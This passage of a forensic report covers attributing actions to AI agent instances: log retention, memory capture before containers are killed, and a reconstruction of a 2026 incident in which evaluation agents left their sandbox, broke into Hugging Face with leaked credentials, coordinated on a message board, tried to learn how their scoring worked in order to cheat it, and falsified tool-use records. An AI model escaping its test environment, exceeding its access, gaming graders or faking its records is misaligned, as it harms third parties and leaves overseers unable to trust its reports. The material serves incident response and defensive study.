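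The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in 2021. According to the board, the company had stopped rotating keys of this kind after an outage. More rotation would have helped, because services that no longer trusted the old key would have rejected the forged tokens. Microsoft has since extended the standard retention period for its audit log from 90 to 180 days, still far less than the two years between the suspected leak and its discovery.

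Retention periods also limit how long investigators can use issuance records to detect forged tokens. A forged token has no issuance record, but once the issuer deletes its old entries, genuine tokens from that period have none either.

#### Anthropic's transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. The models ran without the monitoring Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its public models, so an immediate alert was less likely.

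The review worked because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. By September it had searched 481 million of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The transcripts distinguished these four runs, which a credential shared by every run could not have done. They could also show what each model had been told, which no issuance record contains. Here, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

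#### The Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got into the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Services Australia heard about it on 10 September, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). These dates are 84 days apart, but they are in different time zones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, places the access at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia and OpenAI's email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, so the gap was just under 83 days. An investigator who mixes time zones in a log search could search the wrong day.

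OpenAI found the access in its own records. It began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the government's systems had not detected the access and that the investigation will examine why.

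Services Australia's security team first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. If the portal's logs were kept for 90 days, the entries from the morning of 19 June would have expired two days later, on 17 September.

Issuance records would not have helped Services Australia, because the model got in "without a private account or password", as OpenAI's email put it. There was no credential to trace. OpenAI's statement also describes activity at three other Australian agencies, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) sets out:

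- At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the model used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. These probably didn't distinguish the model from other visitors.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key. A log of that key's use might point to the key's owner instead of the agents.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents went through third-party browsing and download services, so the institute's log may contain those services' network addresses.

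In all these cases, the best evidence of which agent instance acted was in OpenAI's records, which were slow and expensive to search. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, says OpenAI had 50 petabytes of data to review and was working through it month by month with the help of AI. The company found the further New South Wales access only on 29 September, almost seven weeks after it documented the Medicare case.

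OpenAI's account of the Medicare case also changed. On 10 September it said by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In its 28 September statement, as reported by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have found more in its records after the email, or it may have used the word "credentials" differently in the two texts. An organisation that receives such a notice should therefore ask for the underlying records and suspend the deletion of its own logs while the investigation continues.

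## Saving the state of a running agent before access is cut off

The logs and issuance records described so far are stored outside the agent's container. If monitoring software raises an alert while the agent is still running, the running copy holds further evidence that no other system has. The usual response to the alert can destroy that evidence within milliseconds.

### Evidence that exists only in the running copy

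Suppose copy 17 of the invoice agent deletes payment records at 14:07:12 and an alert follows a second later. The accounting log, the issuer's log and Kubernetes's record of when the container started and stopped will survive whatever happens to the container. The container's memory holds the agent's working context (its instructions, the emails it has read and the results of its tool calls), along with the current token, any private key and the state of open connections. The context is lost when the process ends unless the agent's program saves each conversation to a database as it runs.

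*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by volatility, meaning how quickly it decays. The memory of the chips that run the model comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The text assembled for the model is second, followed by requests in transit and the ordinary memory of the agent's program. Logs, document stores and model weights last longer. The paper describes recovering chip memory as largely aspirational with current tools. Losing that memory probably matters less than its rank suggests, because the model computes most of it from the text it receives, and an investigator who has the text can read it more easily.

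Responders can use the token in memory to identify a copy even if the issuer kept no log. If they save copy 17's memory before its token expires at 14:10:40, they can match that token to the identifier in the accounting log. A minute later, the program will have replaced the token and may have overwritten the old one. If it has, rotation has destroyed this link unless the program logged the token's identifier on receipt. A permanent credential unique to copy 17 would have stayed in memory for as long as the copy ran.

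Responders can save a running program with CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool that freezes a process and writes a checkpoint to disk containing its memory, open files and connections. The checkpoint can also show which copy of the program it came from. An example in CRIU's documentation lists the container's unique ID, its pod, its software image and the times of creation and capture. *XMPIaaS* (2026) explains that CRIU needs plugins to save state held in hardware devices or in some parts of the operating system.

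### How a standard response erases it

A common response to a compromised program is to revoke its credentials, rotate the secrets it could read, kill it and start a clean copy in a new container. This ends the harm and leaves no altered software running. But killing the process releases its memory for reuse, and the new container starts from the original image, without the files the old one wrote.

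*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), a joint advisory from security agencies in five countries, warns against acting too soon. One common mistake it lists is repairing systems before responders have saved their data. Another is resetting credentials pre-emptively, because an intruder probably has others and will switch to them. The announcement by CISA (2020), the US agency among the five, is now in an archive of material that may be outdated, but the advice on memory has not changed much. Portland State University's 2026 course *Incident Response* calls "destroying evidence to stop the bleeding" the most common mistake.

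That advice is addressed to people, who can stop and think. Automated security software may kill a container a few milliseconds after an alert.

### The race between capture and containment

CUSTOS, the design by Srinivasan and Paramadilok whose figures on identity logs appeared earlier, adds a component that can hold back an automated kill until it has saved the program's state. They describe the problem with three quantities:

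- The capture time, *t*<sub>C</sub>, runs from the start of the response until a complete file of the saved state exists on the machine.
- The destruction time, *t*<sub>R</sub>, runs from the same moment until the evidence is out of reach.
- The evidence-loss rate, *L* = Pr[*t*<sub>C</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>R</sub>], is the share of events in which capture finishes too late.

These quantities leave out the time a detector needs to raise the alert, and the time needed to copy the file to safe storage.

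On the main test machine, CRIU took a median of 65 milliseconds to save a process with 256 megabytes of memory. The researchers compared this with several ways of stopping a program, assuming that capture starts at the same moment and takes at most 75 milliseconds.

| How the program stops | Time until its memory is gone | Evidence-loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill | 9 milliseconds | 100% |
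| Request to exit, which the program obeys at once | 10 milliseconds | 100% |
| Forced deletion by Kubernetes | 2.1 seconds | 0% |
| Container stop with a 10-second grace period | 10 seconds | 0% |
| Kubernetes deletion with a 30-second grace period | 30 seconds | 0% |

Even a forced Kubernetes deletion therefore leaves time to save a program of this size if capture starts immediately. The main danger is software that kills the process directly.

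In the central experiment, the researchers planted a secret in a container's memory, then started capture and an immediate kill together. They lost the secret in all 1,000 trials. When CUSTOS made the kill wait for capture to finish, they recovered it in all 1,000. These totals were almost entirely predictable from the timings, since saving a whole container took about 160 milliseconds and killing it took 9. The more useful results concern the drawbacks of waiting and which evidence other methods would have saved.

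#### Four responses compared

A second experiment simulated an attack and compared four responses. The researchers looked for two kinds of evidence: markers that had been in memory since the program started, and a connection that the attack opened to an outside server. They ran 200 trials of each response, testing periodic snapshots at two intervals.

| Response | Trials that recovered the markers | Trials that recovered the connection | Added delay | Storage |
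|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture without CUSTOS, immediate kill | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | None | None |
| Capture with CUSTOS, immediate kill | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | None | None |
| Capture with CUSTOS, kill waits | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0.140 seconds | 9.99 MB per event |
| Snapshot every 2 seconds, immediate kill | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | None | 9.35 MB, plus 59.2 KB per second |
| Snapshot every second, immediate kill | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | None | 9.35 MB, plus 119.7 KB per second |

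The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because only the wait differs. None of the 2,284 snapshots contained the connection, because the last one had typically finished about half a second before the kill. A connection that stayed open longer would probably have appeared in one.

Taking regular snapshots didn't delay the kill, but it froze the program for 4.9% of the time at two-second intervals and 9.8% at one-second intervals. Waiting to capture the program's state before the kill froze it once, for about an eighth of a second.

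#### The record outside the container

For every access decision, CUSTOS also writes a short record outside the container, and this record survives even when responders lose the memory. Its usefulness depends on the data other systems supply. Identity logs could fill in far more of the record than network logs could, partly because the network datasets lacked authenticated identities.

Identity logs stayed ahead when the researchers weighted the record's fields in four other ways. But none of the five datasets scored any points for recording the order of events, which an investigator of the invoice agent needs to know. All five datasets also predate today's AI agents, and the researchers didn't try to reconstruct an incident from any of the datasets.

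### Where the protection stops

The CUSTOS experiments used planted evidence and synthetic programs, mostly on individual machines, with no language model and no production deployment. The whole sequence succeeded in all 30 trials on a small Kubernetes cluster, but the saved program was a process under CUSTOS's control, because the Kubernetes interface in that setup didn't expose the container's memory. On a cluster managed by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the researchers couldn't make checkpoints. An operator who rents Kubernetes should find out before an incident whether the provider allows checkpoints.

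The wait also applies only to kills that go through CUSTOS. Some security tools bypass CUSTOS by killing a process from inside the operating system's kernel. A program can also end itself or clear its own memory, which took 3 to 7 milliseconds in the tests, far less time than capture. The record outside the container and any earlier snapshot would survive.

Saving memory for every suspicious event would take up too much space. The researchers' model of a busy service assumes 500 decisions a second, 2% of them high-risk. If the service can capture memory only once every 20 seconds, it can do so for about one in 200 high-risk events. Even with that limit, it would need about 46 terabytes of storage for all its records. An operator with forty invoice agents therefore needs an alert that identifies the right copy.

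The alert also has to come at the right moment. The researchers triggered captures with two detectors, one watching the program's requests to the operating system and the other watching network traffic. Captures triggered by either detector contained all the planted memory markers. However, the first capture contained the attack's connection in all 1,000 trials with the operating system detector, but in only 763 with the network detector.

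None of this helps if the container is gone before anyone discovers the incident. In the cases that took OpenAI and Anthropic 54 days or more to find, nobody would have known to save anything, and the investigators depended on records the companies had kept anyway.

### Snapshots taken before anyone knows what matters

Periodic snapshots can cover some of the time before an alert. Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, built a system that saves a container's state every two or three seconds. After the first snapshot it saves only the memory that has changed, and it links the snapshots with hashes so that an investigator can detect later alterations. (Srinivasan and Paramadilok reproduced the schedule of this method for their comparison, but not the complete system.)

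In one test, Stoyanov and colleagues took 19 snapshots over 43 seconds and recovered a short-lived malicious program that had left nothing in the container's logs or files. The snapshots also contained the data the program had sent out, because a program's memory holds messages in readable form before they are encrypted. An investigator can compare successive snapshots to place an event between two of them. This could help show whether a forged email was in an invoice agent's memory before the agent made a change.

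The overhead of snapshots depends heavily on the program. Taking one every three seconds produced about 663 megabytes of data an hour for a small web application and 18 gigabytes an hour for the web server NGINX. Each snapshot also paused NGINX for about 1.2 seconds, so at that rate the server would be paused about 40% of the time, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim of minimal overhead. Continuous snapshots therefore seem impractical for most agents, though an operator could start them when an agent first behaves oddly.

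An agent's context is mostly text, so its program can log it as it changes with far less overhead than a memory snapshot requires. But the operating system takes a snapshot from outside, without relying on the agent's program to record its state correctly. The log covers the whole conversation, and investigators can check it against a snapshot of what was in memory at one moment.

Software that copies running agents may eventually shorten the pause. *TClone* (2026) duplicates the desktop environments of agents that operate a computer through its screen, so they can try several actions. The duplicate initially shares memory with the original, and the system writes the state to disk later, in the background. An operator could in principle keep the duplicate as evidence and kill the original at once, although the system wasn't designed for this.

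### Whether waiting gives a harmful agent more time

Any wait before killing a harmful agent could let it delete more records. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested this with a program that kept writing to disk, comparing how much it wrote during the wait with how much it wrote in an equal period of normal running.

| When the kill goes ahead | Length of the wait | Reduction in the program's activity |
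|---|---|---|
| When capture finishes | 0.175 seconds | 93.0% |
| When the saved file reaches durable storage, with the program running again meanwhile | 1.31 seconds | 12.2% |
| When the saved file reaches durable storage, with the program still frozen | 1.34 seconds | 98.1% |

The objection is therefore strong only if the agent keeps running during the wait instead of being frozen. Freezing is also quick. In tests by Stoyanov and colleagues, it took under half a millisecond for the small application and about 8 milliseconds for NGINX, roughly as long as an immediate kill took in the CUSTOS tests on other machines.

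Under CUSTOS, the kill goes ahead after a set time even if capture hasn't finished. An operator can set that time to zero where any delay is too dangerous. That would make sense, for example, for an agent that controls physical machinery, if freezing it isn't a safe way to stop it.

When people carry out the response, the waits are much longer and the order of steps matters more. *Kubernetes incident response*, a checklist from the security vendor Wiz, schedules blocking the network for the first 15 minutes, saving memory for the next 15, and replacing compromised tokens only after half an hour. Until then, someone who has copied a token could keep using it from another machine. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* puts blocking network traffic and revoking credentials before saving memory. This contains the harm sooner, but blocking traffic may cut the connection that an investigator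 wants to see. Elsewhere, AWS describes collecting the evidence first and isolating the container afterwards.

Responders can restrict an agent in several ways that leave its memory intact:

- They can freeze the container, which stops the agent from doing anything.
- They can reduce its permissions, so that the invoice agent can still read records but not change them. The 2020 advisory suggests this when responders don't want to alert an intruder.
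- They can block its network traffic, at some risk to evidence about its connections.

Responders also have to protect the container from routine clean-up. AWS recommends turning on termination protection for the machine, keeping new work off it, and labelling the container as part of an investigation. A frozen container may fail Kubernetes's health checks, which can trigger a restart and erase the memory responders were trying to save.

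### Revoking a credential and killing its holder

Revoking an agent's credential and killing the agent put different evidence at risk and stop different kinds of harm, though incident plans often list them as one step.

| | After revoking the credential | After killing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context and keys in memory | Remain, unless the program discards them or exits | Lost, unless saved elsewhere |
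| Open connections | May close when the service ends the session | Lost |
| The issuer's record of the grant | May be deleted in the clean-up that OAuth permits | Remains for its normal retention period |
| Use of a copied bearer token | Stops once the service learns of the revocation | Continues until the token expires |
| Use of the agent's other credentials | Continues | Stops for this copy, but not for anyone who has copied them |

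A running program may react to revocation. When its token stops working, it may close the conversation, try to log in again or exit, and each of these can change or erase what is in memory. A frozen program can't react. For the invoice agent, a sensible order would therefore be:

1. Freeze copy 17 and protect its container from deletion or restart.
2. Have the issuer preserve its records of the token and the grant, then revoke them.
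3. Save the container's memory, connections and files. This can happen at the same time as step 2.
4. Copy the saved state to separate storage while the container stays frozen.
5. Kill the container, fix the cause and start a clean copy.

Agents that run their own model on a GPU need a different freezing procedure, because the usual way of freezing a container prevents Nvidia's checkpoint tool from locking the work on the GPU (*CRIUgpu*, 2025). CRIUgpu gets around this by resuming the processes, interrupting them in a different way, and leaving the container frozen again once it has saved them. An operator should test this before relying on it in an emergency.

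The saved state needs protection because it contains whatever passwords, tokens and keys were in memory. A five-minute access token will probably have expired before anyone opens the file, but a refresh token or a permanent API key may still work months later. Responders should revoke refresh tokens and permanent keys even if they have no reason to suspect theft.

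## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed

In July 2026, two companies had to work out what a large group of AI agents had done, when most of the agents had already stopped running. Investigators could no longer freeze the agents and save their memory, so they relied on logs, copied files and credentials that no longer worked.

OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks for measuring how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. From 8 July, agents running these models got out of the test environment and onto the public internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks and clues to how OpenAI would score them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, partly with credentials that other people had left exposed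 online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. To attribute an action to one agent instance, they had to pick out one run from hundreds that used the same two models, worked on similar tasks and shared their findings.

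### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI's agents downloaded software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted in its research environment. Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which OpenAI says was by design. The credential could therefore show that a request came from a research workload, but not which one. Each run had its own container, so a separate credential for each container would have distinguished the runs.

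Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory by late June, and their activity made it unavailable on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt service online on 6 July and removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

OpenAI's report names no replacement credential. Its timeline instead shows agents using the rebuilt service anonymously. On 9 July, Artifactory issued them anonymous access tokens valid for a year. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) likewise describes agents communicating from 8 July through a part of the service that required no login. Willison compiled that timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

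The agents thus went from sharing one identity to having none. Short credential lifetimes caused neither problem, because rotating the shared credential more often would have left it just as ambiguous, and the anonymous tokens lasted a year.

Attribution was also difficult at Hugging Face because the agents used other people's credentials. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. After that, a log entry under one of those users' names could have come from the user or from any agent that had read the post. Agents also shared a credential they had taken from Hugging Face's production systems, and a separate run later used it.

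### Names the agents gave themselves

The agents signed their message board posts with names they had made up, often based on their tasks, which provided another way to tell them apart. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project and only later learned that it was an agent's name. With more complete data, they found that a name usually referred to one agent throughout, with occasional mix-ups.

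Any agent could post on the message board under another's name. On 13 July, one agent admitted on the board that it had done so by accident and had set off an unwanted response. Agents then began signing some messages cryptographically, posting public keys beside their names so that others could check later messages against them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, out of roughly 63,000 messages that week.

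These signatures could show that whoever held a key had written several messages. They couldn't show which run held the key, because the scheme had no certificates and no issuer had checked this before the agent posted the key. Verifying signatures was also optional, and in at least one case an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

### How rotated credentials linked the two companies

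On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory roles. OpenAI traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

The agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI preserved those files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials rotated, and Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its response to the intrusion.

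The two credentials no longer worked at Hugging Face, but the investigators only needed to know whether both companies had found the same ones. OpenAI had copies because it had preserved the agents' files. Hugging Face must have kept the old values, or hashes or identifiers that let it recognise them.

It also mattered that Hugging Face could tell why it had rotated these two credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company replaced the affected credentials and also began a wider rotation of secrets as a precaution. If its records had shown only that a credential was no longer in use, OpenAI couldn't have inferred that the intruder had taken it.

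Even so, the match didn't prove that there had been a single intrusion, because the agents had used some credentials that were exposed on the internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the two matching credentials came from public sources or from inside Hugging Face, and it treats the match as showing only that a common incident was possible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service, which both supported the connection. The hostname was probably the strongest evidence of the three because it pointed specifically to OpenAI.

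Preservation also affected how far back investigators could look. OpenAI has said that agents first wrote a file to the old Artifactory service on 20 April, 90 days before the July alert. It could probably date the file because of the storage it preserved on 5 July. But the rebuilt service started empty, and Wijk and colleagues received only one transcript from before the change, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from 26 June to 6 July.

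OpenAI could also have acted on evidence it already had. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Identifying the individual agent would have added little to that decision, because responders already knew which evaluation was responsible.

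### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts when it began investigating. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the records came from a sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base for the attack. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running the sandbox, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while working to stop the intrusion.

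Investigators matched the logs with records from Hugging Face's own processing machines, containers and API. They grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, averaging about 160 an hour. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face production worker to 11 July, so many of the earlier actions were probably preparation.

The sandbox logs contained the commands, and Hugging Face's own logs, which came from a different system, could help confirm their effects. Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox logs, so 17,600 is the number of recovered actions, and the true total may be higher.

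Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service included a setting that makes the service simulate the command instead of running it. A log of only the command names, without their settings, would have given the false impression of an attempt to destroy data.

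Hugging Face analysed the records with language models, which it says took hours instead of days. The safety filters on hosted commercial models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company.

This work didn't reveal whose agents they were. When Hugging Face published its first account, it had analysed more than 17,000 events and still didn't know which model had produced them. It could describe the attacker's actions in detail, but OpenAI had the evidence needed to assign them to individual runs.

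OpenAI's records also made the agents' motives clearer. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat it. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It judged that this was the main motive for about 60% of them and that about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail and note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

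### Tracing messages to individual runs

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between late July and mid-August. Their main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of one run. The board had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files after reassembly.

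OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this set covered, the investigators sampled messages from the board and looked for the runs that had written them. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. After a more thorough search, OpenAI traced 6 of the 15, and then about 25% of a larger sample of roughly 300. The selected transcripts therefore contained only a minority of the relevant activity, which nobody could have known from the transcripts alone.

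OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for the board's location. Some of them were already in the first set. The investigators repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen messages that weren't part of shared files.

The text of their report gives these results:

- For 93 messages, an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message.
- For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but not the exact action.
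- For one message, it found no agent.

The accompanying table lists seven messages in the middle group, which brings the table's total to 101, so the investigators probably miscounted or counted one message twice.

From this test, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of relevant board activity. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity, because parts of many transcripts are missing. Both estimates are reasonable but not very precise, since the sample had only 100 messages. If 99 of 100 messages have a known author, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 94.5% to almost 100%. For the 93 messages with a known action, the range is about 86% to 97%.

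Investigators traced some of the most important steps to individual agent instances weeks later, without a separate credential for each run. They found that one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and obtained the first files from a Hugging Face server the next morning. A different agent was the first to run commands there that afternoon.

Investigators could also trace some of the instructions that agents gave one another. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work that came from it, sometimes through other agents. OpenAI had not authorized these delegations, so an OAuth token that listed approved actors would not have recorded them. The evidence for them was on the message board and in the transcripts.

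The main records therefore differed in what they could contribute:

| Record | What it could identify | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | An OpenAI research workload | Which run |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Activity on Hugging Face's systems | Whose agents were responsible |
| Logs from the outside sandbox | Commands the agents ran | Which model was behind them |
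| Message board | A name an agent had chosen | Which run used the name |
| OpenAI's transcripts | One run, with its actions and reasoning | The exact time of each action |

### Dating actions without timestamps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, it was harder to establish the order of events across several hundred agents working at once.

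The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example from a command that displays the date or a web server's reply. They used these as fixed points and estimated the times in between by spacing the steps evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again 60 steps later at 10:30, the method would date the twentieth step to 10:10, even if the agent had spent the first 20 minutes waiting for one slow command.

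To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between fixed points, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes.

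The large test probably makes the method look more accurate than it was, because fixed points tended to cluster and the test used only points with others nearby. The worst error was about nine hours. Wijk and colleagues warn that estimates may be wrong by hours where fixed points are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript. In one case, an action appeared to happen before the message board existed, and they suspect that the time, the order of the transcript or the classification of the action was wrong.

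Errors of a few minutes often don't matter. The investigators could still date the surge of agents into the attack to the morning of 11 July. But when two agents made similar discoveries a minute apart, the estimated times can't show which came first. If one agent replied to the other or reused its files, the content of the messages is better evidence of the order.

### Missing and unreliable records

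Some of the activity was missing because containers had been reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its recent actions from the transcript, but messages it had posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that had lost the relevant activity this way. In its later reasoning, the agent described finding messages it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

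Some transcripts also end too early. In the sample, three messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent that probably wrote them had ended. A script the agent had left running sent one of them. An investigator who finds such a message has to attribute it to the run that started the script, even though the model may have taken no action when it was sent.

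Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token here is a short piece of text), so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have detected them. This seriously weakens claims about motive, but it matters less for tracing a message to a run, because a person can check the answer by finding the message's text in the transcript.

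The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They noticed no redactions in the transcripts but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their test with the 100 messages is valuable partly because it compared two of OpenAI's records and so would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts.

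OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory, so agents may have altered the board before it was copied. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt before 14 July, and they had no transcripts of the later activity. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly. An earlier copy, stored where the agents had no access, would have made this easier to confirm.

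Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool use, all of which appeared to be small tests. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

The two findings may concern different logs or different runs, since OpenAI makes its statement while discussing behaviour in both training and evaluations. But Wijk and colleagues think a model grading the evaluation would probably have used transcripts like theirs, so it's unclear how both findings can hold for the July runs. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on the same day, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

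Until someone resolves this, an investigator shouldn't treat a transcript alone as proof that an agent ran a particular command. Investigators can check commands that reached Hugging Face's systems against its logs, because a false entry in OpenAI's records would have no matching event in those logs. For commands that stayed within OpenAI's environment, they need another independent record, such as one signed by the tool itself.

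### What the credentials' lifetimes changed

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* lists short-lived credentials among the lessons of the incident. This is sensible advice because the agents found user credentials that still worked after their owners had exposed them online. Many of these would probably have been useless if they had lasted only an hour.

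Short credential lifetimes would have helped less once the agents were inside, because a program they had installed on Hugging Face's workers collected and uploaded temporary credentials. Replacing a signing key might have made more difference. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to create a new administrator token. The token would have failed if Artifactory had stopped trusting that key in the meantime. Because at least two groups of agents had access to the key, a valid signature made with it couldn't show which group had created a token.

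The credential match shows that rotated credentials can still be useful evidence, but it connected two companies' investigations and didn't identify an agent. The reconstruction doesn't test whether rotation destroys the link between an action and an agent instance. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an action that they couldn't trace because a token had expired, and neither discusses SPIFFE. Only nine days passed between the first leak from Hugging Face's production systems and the match, so the case provides little evidence about logs that operators delete after a month or more.

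If each run had used its own short-lived token and Artifactory had logged the token's identifier, investigators might not have had to search through 1,300 transcripts. The token's validity period would also have limited the error in their time estimates. But these agents readily shared credentials with one another, so reliable attribution would have required tokens bound to a private key that the agents couldn't copy or share.

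## What a signed and preserved chain of custody requires

The investigators of the July 2026 intrusion had more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI had kept and supplied all of them, and some contained falsified records of tool use. The investigators needed reason to believe that the records were accurate when they were made and that nobody had changed them since, and more logging would not have provided it.

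A chain of custody is a documented account of who held a piece of evidence, when, and how they kept it unaltered. Logging is only the act of writing a record. A chain of custody provides integrity, meaning that the record hasn't changed since. A record with integrity can still be false. Suppose the invoice agent's log contains the entry "supplier confirmed the new account by phone". If there was no phone call, the entry is false even if nobody has touched it. If there was a call but a dozen administrators could have edited the log for three months, the entry is true but the company can't show it.

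A chain of custody would help only if the call took place. Srinivasan and Paramadilok accept the same limit for CUSTOS, which can detect changes to a record but can't establish that its content was true. Whether a court would admit the record is a separate, legal question.

### A recorder outside the agent's control

An intruder who controls an agent's program can also control any log the program writes. Operators can avoid this by placing a separate recorder between the agent and the services it calls. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes such a recorder, a gateway that runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The agent's program sends each proposed tool call to the gateway, which checks it against a policy, logs its decision, and replies with permission or a refusal before the call runs.

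The gateway also ties each call to a person's message. The user's software adds a code to every message, computed from a secret key shared with the gateway. The agent's program must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to each tool call. An investigator can then find out which of the clerk's messages came before a deletion, although the agent may have acted on an email it read after that message. As with the shared keys in TLS, the gateway holds the same key and could have produced the code itself, so the code is weak evidence for an outsider.

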